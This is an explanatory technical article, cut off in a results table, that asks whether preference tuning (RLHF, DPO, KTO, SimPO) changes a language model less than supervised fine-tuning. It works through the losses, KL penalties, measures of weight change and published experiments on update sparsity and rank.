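# Does preference tuning change less of a model than supervised fine-tuning does?

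## The two kinds of training and where the claim comes from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to example answers written by people or by another model. Preference tuning trains it on judgements about which answers are better. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited when it released ChatGPT.

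Many people expect preference tuning to make smaller and more local changes to a model than supervised fine-tuning does. They have reasonable grounds for this, both in the mathematics of the two methods and in the order in which developers apply them.

### What a language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

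$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy". The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. Every kind of training adjusts $\theta$, which changes the probabilities. "Changes less" could therefore refer to the weights or to the probabilities, and a small change in one doesn't imply a small change in the other.

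### The usual order of training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages added, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the fact, but the later training changed what came after it.

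Supervised fine-tuning normally comes next and teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning follows. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for learning what people prefer, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million supervised examples and about a million preference pairs.

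Tülu 3's last stage was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on about 10,000 prompts. Such stages have since grown very large across the field. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing the final number in a math problem with the known solution, and training makes successful answers more likely, often with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). This training shares methods with RLHF but uses no preference judgments. Much of the research that compares SFT with "RL" uses this kind, so those results do not automatically carry over to preference tuning.

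The order of the training stages has also become less fixed. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models, then merging their skills into one model. A finished model's distance from its base is therefore weak evidence about any single method.

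### The loss for supervised fine-tuning

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For supervised fine-tuning it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts and example answers and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the pressure is greatest where the example departs most from what the model would have written. Pretraining uses the same loss. The practical differences are that developers leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum and take smaller steps. For the OLMo 2 models, Lambert reports a peak learning rate (the size of each step) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning.

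This formula doesn't refer to the model's starting point, so only the step size, the number of steps and the data limit how far the model moves from it. The formula also has no term that penalizes bad answers. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) showed the effect of this by training a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in a dataset of paired dialogues. The probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones, because imitation had pulled the model towards the style of the whole dataset, including the rejected answers.

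### RLHF: a reward and a penalty for moving

Preference data consists of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). RLHF first fits a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

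The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training sets the reward model's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The language model then trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

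The model writes answers $y$, and training raises their average score. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

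KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and otherwise its value depends on which model comes first in the formula. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model might give each 50% and the trained model might give them 90% and 10%. With the trained model first, as in RLHF, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. With the reference model first, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If training drives the second answer down to 0.1%, the gap widens, and the two figures become about 0.69 and 2.76.

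Because of that asymmetry, the RLHF penalty, which puts the trained model first, discourages new behaviour far more than it protects old behaviour. Abandoning an answer that the reference used half the time adds at most 0.69 to the penalty, even if the model never gives that answer again. Taking up an answer to which the reference gave almost no probability adds much more. Supervised fine-tuning reverses the order. Lambert shows that minimising its loss amounts to minimising the divergence with the data's distribution first and the model second.

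### The best possible outcome, and DPO

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. Writing the KL term out as an average and rearranging turns the whole objective into a single divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and a fixed target, and that divergence is smallest when the two coincide. The target is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

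where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by an exponential of the reward, and rescale. An answer with probability zero under the reference stays at zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as a case of updating on evidence, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as what one has learned.

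A made-up example shows how much $\beta$ matters. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | about 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

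At β = 1, the optimum only mildly reweights the reference model's answers. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reference model gave once in a hundred tries is given almost every time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. The equation above can be solved for the reward. An answer's reward is then β times the logarithm of how much more probable the optimal model makes it than the reference does, plus a term in $Z(x)$ that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss directly on the language model:

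$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ compares the trained model's probability for an answer with the reference model's, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference triples. At the start of training, the ratio is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on how large the preferred answer's ratio is relative to the rejected answer's, so it can also fall while both answers become less likely.

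*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO, carried by the reference model. This is true of the derivation, but the DPO loss has no term that measures the divergence during training. The loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, so how the probabilities of all other answers change depends on how the network generalises.

DPO has many variants, and they differ in ways that matter for any claim about small changes:

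- KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable; its standard form keeps the reference model and has no imitation term.
- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and has no imitation term either.
- ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, drops the reference model and adds a weighted penalty on the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss, so imitation is part of it.

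SimPO has no KL penalty, yet Meng and colleagues measured a low divergence from the starting model, so the penalty may not be necessary to keep a preference-tuned model close to its starting point. They attribute the low divergence to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a small default learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for DPO on a model with 8 billion weights, which is one-twentieth of the OLMo 2 figure for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the learning rate, which developers choose.

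### Whose answers the model learns from

Training data also differs in where the answers come from. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Classic RLHF uses on-policy data. The model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, training updates the weights, and the updated model writes the next batch. Off-policy data comes from any other source. For example, the preference stage of Olmo 3 used preferred answers from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected answers from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B.

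Lambert notes that writers on preference tuning often use "on-policy" more loosely, for data that came from the checkpoint where preference tuning began. For example, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from their starting model, kept the best and worst by an automatic score, and called this setup closer to on-policy. In the strict sense, such data becomes off-policy at the first weight update.

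The source of the answers and the loss can be chosen independently. A developer can run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own best answers, which is called rejection sampling, or run DPO on text the model would never have produced. Comparing SFT on human-written answers with on-policy reinforcement learning changes both the source and the loss at once.

### Why people expected a smaller change

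One reason for the claim is that preference tuning usually begins after supervised fine-tuning has turned a model that continues text into one that answers questions, so the largest visible change has already happened. That difference comes from the order of the stages, since a second round of supervised fine-tuning would start from the same point. The supervised stage is also not always necessary. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO, a preference-tuning method, worked about as well without it on Llama models with 13 and 30 billion weights. In those models, preference tuning had to produce the entire change.

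The penalty for moving away from the reference model is a better reason to expect preference tuning to change less of the model, since the supervised fine-tuning loss has no such penalty. How much the penalty limits change depends on $\beta$ and on the spread of rewards (see the table above). SimPO and ORPO don't use this penalty.

The most intuitive argument for the claim is that preference tuning only reorders answers the model can already give. A comparison between two of the model's own answers adds no new text and only favours one answer over the other. In supervised fine-tuning, an expert's written answer may be very different from anything the model would produce, but the model is still trained to imitate it. Rafailov and colleagues described the aim of preference tuning as selecting desired behaviour from a model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". Lambert calls a broader version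 of this argument the elicitation theory. On this theory, the base model holds most of the potential and later training draws it out, much as a Formula 1 team improves a car all season on the same chassis.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, an answer with a 1% probability is one "the model can already give", yet raising it to 99.9% changes the model's behaviour completely. Second, the elicitation idea does not distinguish preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning. The 2023 paper *LIMA* gives the best-known statement of the idea, the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a format. The paper's evidence was a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples. If the hypothesis is correct, supervised fine-tuning can also change a model only slightly. Lambert thinks the hypothesis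 is wrong as a general account, and expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter training recipes, now that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget.

The claim also comes partly from RLHF's reputation. Lambert recalls that RLHF became known as "just style transfer" and so became associated with small, unimportant changes, a view he disputes. One of his own examples shows where that view came from. When asked to explain RLHF, the Tülu 3 70B model wrote four paragraphs of prose after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, it gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bold headings. One prompt is weak evidence, but many users will recognise the pattern. All of these arguments concern what a model writes and give no direct evidence about how many weights move or what happens inside the network.

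### Why it matters for alignment

Developers use preference tuning to adjust tone, but it is also one of their main tools for making a model refuse dangerous requests and avoid stating falsehoods. For example, Rafailov and colleagues say a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. A small change suits that aim because the model keeps its knowledge of the misconception and only stops asserting it.

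The same reasoning is more worrying when preference tuning leaves in place an ability to write malware or a habit of abuse. If the tuning only makes such output improbable, an unusual prompt or a little further training might make it probable again. A larger change to the model might remove the ability or habit more thoroughly, or might damage useful abilities without removing it. A developer who sees a model refuse a thousand harmful requests in a row learns something about how likely it is to comply now, but very little about how easily that likelihood could rise again.

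## What "changes less" can mean, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

The claim that preference tuning changes less of a model than supervised fine-tuning leaves open how to measure change and what causes the difference. Two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose a model has 100 weights, and run A changes 4 of them by 1.0 each while run B changes all 100 by 0.1 each. Run A changes fewer weights, but run B moves the model a shorter Euclidean distance from its starting weights (1.0, compared with 2.0 for run A).

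| | Run A | Run B | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights altered | 4 | 100 | A |
| Sum of the changes | 4 | 10 | A |
| Euclidean length | 2 | 1 | B |
| Largest single change | 1.0 | 0.1 | B |

The Euclidean length is the square root of the summed squared changes, so large changes count disproportionately. No row of the table measures what happens to the model's answers. That depends on which weights moved and in which direction.

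### Ways to measure a change

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training, $\theta_1$ the weights after it, and $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$ the weight update. Researchers have used at least seven kinds of measure:

- Share of weights altered. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define update sparsity as $1 - \lVert\Delta\rVert_0 / n$, where $n$ is the number of weights and $\lVert\Delta\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries of the update.
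- Size of the update. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, uses $\lVert\Delta\rVert / \lVert\theta_0\rVert$, the Euclidean length of the update as a fraction of the length of the original weights.
- Location. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes the Euclidean length separately for the attention weights of each layer. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) compares the update with the principal directions of the original matrices, the ones along which those matrices act most strongly.
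- Rank, the number of independent directions that the update to a weight matrix uses.
- Shift in output probabilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use the KL divergence with the starting model first, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)]$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) works token by token with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.
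- Abilities lost, usually the drop in score on benchmarks unrelated to the training.
- Features and circuits altered. A crude version is the distance between the model's internal activations on the same text before and after training. Finer versions test whether a feature still responds to the same text, or whether the same circuit still produces a behaviour. These have no single agreed formula.

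Several of these measures depend on a further choice. Update sparsity depends on how close a parameter's values before and after training must be to count as equal. For one model trained with KTO, Mukherjee and colleagues report 72% sparsity with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and 96% with their default of 10⁻⁵. KL divergence depends on the prompts, since training a model on mathematics might change its outputs a lot on equations and hardly at all on poetry.

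Rank is the easiest measure to misread. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ called a singular value. One way to get a rank is to count the directions with at least 1% of the top one's strength. Another is the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which is small when the top direction dominates. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, computed both for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as a share of the maximum possible:

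| Update | Directions above 1% of the top | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 97% | 10% |
| DPO after that SFT | 97% | 5% |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped | 97% | 5% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 44% |

Fine-tuning looks almost like noise by the simple count, but the SFT update is about 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both are correct because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Randomly swapping half the preference labels left nothing to learn but barely changed the shape of the DPO update, so rank gives little information about whether a model has learned the preferences.

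The choice of measure also matters in released models. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model, Shiromani found that the SFT stage moved the weights by 16% of their length and the DPO stage by 0.09%, a ratio of about 180. Shiromani also estimated how much each update shifts the model's output probabilities, compared with a random update of the same size. The SFT update had about 6 times the effect of a random one, and the DPO update about 6,200 times. Comparing only the sizes of the updates would greatly understate the DPO stage's effect on the model's answers.

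The size of a weight change is also only loosely related to how much a model's abilities change. Shenfeld and colleagues found cases of large weight changes without forgetting, and of forgetting after small weight changes.

### Three possible causes

Even when a measure shows a smaller change after preference tuning, people can mean different things by "changes less." They may mean that the preference stage of a typical pipeline changes the model less than the SFT stage, which anyone can check by comparing released checkpoints. They may mean that a preference loss changes the model less than an imitation loss when everything else is equal. Or they may mean that training on a model's own answers changes it less than training on someone else's, whichever loss the developer uses.

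These versions lead to different advice. If the preference stage changes little only because developers give it a small learning rate, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same learning rate might do as well. If the data is the cause, SFT on the model's own answers should have the same benefit, and DPO on another model's answers should not.

A two-by-two grid helps separate the loss from the data. One axis is whether the data is on-policy, and the other is whether training uses negative examples, meaning answers whose probability it pushes down. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) already grouped methods by these two properties.

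| | No negative examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy data | SFT on answers from people or another model | Offline DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO |
| On-policy data | SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Online DPO, PPO, GRPO |

SFT on filtered answers is the rejection sampling mentioned earlier. Online DPO draws pairs of answers from the current model, gets a judgement on which is better, applies the DPO loss and repeats. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLHF, compares each answer's score with the score a second network predicts.

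GRPO makes that comparison within a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average, which gives 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, and then rescales these values. Training raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. SFT on filtered answers uses weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the wrong answers contribute nothing to the update.

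Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method for each combination of data source and use of negative examples, training on the same science questions each time. They found that the data source affected how far the outputs moved more than the use of negative examples did.

Real training data often falls between the rows. For example, Meng and colleagues sampled answers from their starting model before training with SimPO. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run and found only slightly more forgetting than with GRPO itself. Each of those answers was on-policy for the version of the model that wrote it, but not for the model that later trained on it. On-policy distillation, the subject of *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, does not fit the columns well, because the model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies a target for every token.

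### What else differs between typical runs

Most published comparisons of the SFT and preference stages change much more than the loss. The technical report *Tulu 3* (2024) gives unusually full settings. These are for the version with 8 billion weights:

| | SFT | DPO | RL with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 base | SFT model | DPO model |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
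| Data | 939,344 prompts with answers | 271,409 preference pairs | about 30,000 prompts |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 | about 3 |
| Examples per batch | 128 | 128 | 224 |

(Lambert's round figures, quoted earlier, are higher for the preference pairs and lower for the checkable prompts.) The version with 70 billion weights used smaller learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, again in a ratio of ten to one.

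These settings alone make it likely that the SFT stage changes the weights much more than the DPO stage. The SFT stage took about 14,700 steps and the DPO stage about 2,100. With Adam, the usual optimizer, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far any weight can move, about 0.07 for SFT and 0.001 for DPO. The SFT limit is around 70 times the DPO limit, and this ratio doesn't depend on the choice of loss.

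Shiromani also ran a comparison that removes most of these differences. Both SFT and DPO started from the same base model and trained on UltraFeedback for 600 steps, with the same batch size and a constant learning rate. The table gives the size of the final update relative to the original weights.

| Model and learning rate | SFT | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13% | 0.032% | 4.1 |
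| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60% | 0.29% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7% | 3.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13% | 0.058% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60% | 0.55% | 1.1 |

DPO moved the weights less than SFT in every matched pair, so the loss function may explain some of the difference. But SFT moved them only 1.1 to 4.1 times as far, compared with about 180 times in the released Olmo 3 model. The learning rate can also reverse the ranking. On the smaller model, DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ moved the weights more than twice as far as SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

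However, equal steps do not guarantee equal learning. A run can leave a model unchanged because it taught the model nothing, so a fair comparison also needs to match what the training achieved. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, then compared how much the best models of each kind had forgotten at the same level of success on the new task.

The starting checkpoint also affects how much a model changes. *Tulu 3* ran reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems from a DPO model and from the weaker SFT model it was trained from. Both runs reached the same training reward, but at the same $\beta$ the run from the SFT model ended with a larger KL divergence from its starting model.

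The effect of DPO also depends on the preference data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to one SFT model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, separately on five public datasets with identical training settings. The model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was 55% before DPO, 58% after training on Tülu 3's preference data, and 45% after training on a set of code preferences. A single DPO run therefore can't show how much DPO in general preserves.

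Ideally both methods would also receive the same information. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) came close to this with GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights. The task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. For DPO, the correct label became the preferred answer and the wrong label the rejected one. SFT alone reached 89.9% accuracy and DPO alone 89.5%, each in a single run.

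This design makes the data and the gain nearly equal, but it also removes most of the difference between the losses. Feng and Yang write their DPO loss without a reference model. With only two labels, whose probabilities add up to one, that loss at β = 1 is exactly the SFT loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\log p_w - \log p_l) = -\log\frac{p_w}{p_w + p_l} = -\log p_w$$

They settled on β = 0.2, which affects how strongly the loss acts on the model but not which label it makes more likely. Open-ended answers are different because lowering the probability of one bad answer doesn't determine which of the many others will become more likely. A comparison on such answers would be more informative, but it would be harder to match the data for the two methods.

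### When results from checkable rewards carry over

Many comparisons with SFT use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which has nearly the same objective as RLHF. *Tulu 3* replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of training can use PPO or GRPO, answers from the current model, and a KL penalty. A result that depends only on these shared parts should also hold for RLHF with similar settings. The effect of training on the model's own answers is probably one such result.

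Results that depend on the reward itself are less safe to transfer. When every sampled answer to a problem is correct, the rewards are equal, so the differences from the average reward that GRPO uses are all zero and the problem stops changing the model. A reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so the problem can keep changing the model even when the remaining differences are scoring errors.

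Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning converges to the fully successful model closest to its starting point. The proof requires a reward of either 0 or 1, and their experiments used no KL penalty. With a reward model and no penalty, the optimal model always gives the single highest-scoring answer.

Preference labels are also less certain than the answers to mathematics problems. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, a separate reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference in only about 70–80% of pairs.

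Offline DPO is further away still. Like GRPO, it uses negative examples, but its data comes from a fixed set. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used offline DPO for preference tuning, so the safest evidence about models like these comes from experiments that used DPO.

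## How many weights change

The best-known evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who counted how many weights differ between public checkpoints before and after a stage of training. They found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had changed nearly all the weights, while preference tuning and reinforcement learning had left most of them unchanged. Other researchers have since found a similar gap on newer models. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how familiar the training data is to the model, but this explanation has much weaker support than the gap itself.

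### Counting unchanged weights

Update sparsity is the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. It depends on the tolerance, meaning how small a difference counts as no change. Mukherjee and colleagues set this at 0.00001 by default. Even when update sparsity is high, the model still uses all of its weights.

All the checkpoints were in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The last column below comes from the paper's appendix and uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which catches almost every change the format can store.

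| Training | Model | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁵) | Unchanged (tolerance 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Tülu 3 8B and 70B, Eurus 2 7B | about 6–15% | not given |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% | not given |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B, "beta" version | 76.9% | 73.2% |
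| ORPO | Mistral 7B, "alpha" version | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| GRPO, checkable rewards | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The paper's figures for SimPO are inconsistent. The main table lists 86.5% for a model trained from Llama 3 Instruct, but the appendix lists 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for one trained from an SFT checkpoint. Both figures are far above those for SFT, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

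The stricter tolerance lowers some of the figures a lot, particularly for KTO on Eurus and SimPO on Mistral. It can't close the gap, because it could only lower the SFT figures too. The ORPO "alpha" model is the weakest case, since training changed 47% of its weights, well above the 5–30% range in the paper's abstract.

A fixed tolerance also treats large and small weights alike. If a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, the 10⁻⁵ rule counts it as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by checking whether the stored bfloat16 value had changed at all. On a newer set of models, they found that SFT left 0.6–18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left 36–92% unchanged. In one pair of models trained from the same base, Qwen3 14B, SFT left 18.8% unchanged and GRPO left 68.3%. The gap between SFT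 and reinforcement learning therefore does not depend on Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance, although this count included no preference-tuned models.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) used a much coarser test, counting a weight as changed only if it had moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 14.8 billion weights, no weight had moved that far. A figure such as "20% of the weights changed" can therefore mislead, since each of those weights may have moved very little.

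### Scattered changes and full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues found that changes were sparse but spread across the network, both in a DPO model and in a model trained with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics that also rewards intermediate steps. Nearly every layer and weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The only exception was layer normalization, a small component that rescales activations, whose weights hardly changed.

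The updates were also almost full rank. Their rank, averaged over each model's matrices, was 99.8% of the maximum for DPO on Tülu 3 8B, 99.2% for KTO on Llama 3 8B, and 99.4–99.5% for two models trained with checkable rewards.

An update can be sparse without being low-rank, or low-rank without being sparse, though both terms suggest a small update. A diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, of which at most 1,000 are non-zero, so it is at least 99.9% sparse. But if every diagonal entry is non-zero, all of its rows are independent and its rank is 1,000, the highest possible. A matrix of the same size in which every entry is 0.001 has no zeros, but its rows are identical, so its rank is 1. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources, typically makes updates that change many entries but have low rank.

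The rank result is less informative than it seems. If training changes a fifth of a large matrix's entries in scattered positions, the update will almost always have full or nearly full rank, whatever the model has learned. Rank also counts a very weak direction the same as a strong one. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning updates as "low-rank yet effective", with a few dominant directions, and this description can also fit an update that has full or nearly full rank.

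### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model in full and noted which weights had changed. They then retrained the starting model on the same data with the same settings, but set the gradient (the slope that training follows) to zero for every weight that had not changed the first time. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

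The restricted models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones. With DPO, the average score on five reasoning tests was 41.9% after restricted training and 40.3% after full training. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 72.2% after restricted training and 69.8% after full training. The final weights were also similar. At the usual tolerance, 94.0% of the weights matched between the full and restricted models for DPO, and 90.5% matched for PRIME. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched for both methods.

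Much of this agreement was guaranteed, because the restricted run froze most of the weights, and the full run had left those same weights unchanged. If the DPO run resembled the released Tülu 3 model, about 81% of the weights agreed for this reason, and the two runs agreed on only about two-thirds of the weights that were free to move. The same calculation for PRIME gives about 60%. The result at 10⁻⁴ is hard to interpret, because the paper does not report how many weights moved by more than 10⁻⁴. If few did, the starting model would also match the full run's model at that tolerance.

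The scores show that training can succeed while most weights stay fixed. But the experiment didn't compare these weights with an equally large random set, so it doesn't establish that they are special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can succeed on random sets containing less than 1% of the weights.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) found in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* that the choice of weights matters somewhat. Before training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, they picked the weights to which its output probabilities were most sensitive. Training only the top 0.1% achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of the same sizes did substantially worse. Together, these results suggest that many small sets of weights can support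 this kind of learning, some better than others. Both later experiments used checkable rewards, so the only evidence about preference tuning is the single DPO comparison.

### Whether different runs change the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that started from the same model. The baseline is the overlap expected by chance. If the second run changed 36.7% of all weights, it would be expected to change 36.7% of any random set of them.

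| What differed between the runs | Share of the first run's changed weights that also changed in the second | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (both DPO) | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Preference data (both DPO) | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Seed, data and method (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1% | 23.0% |

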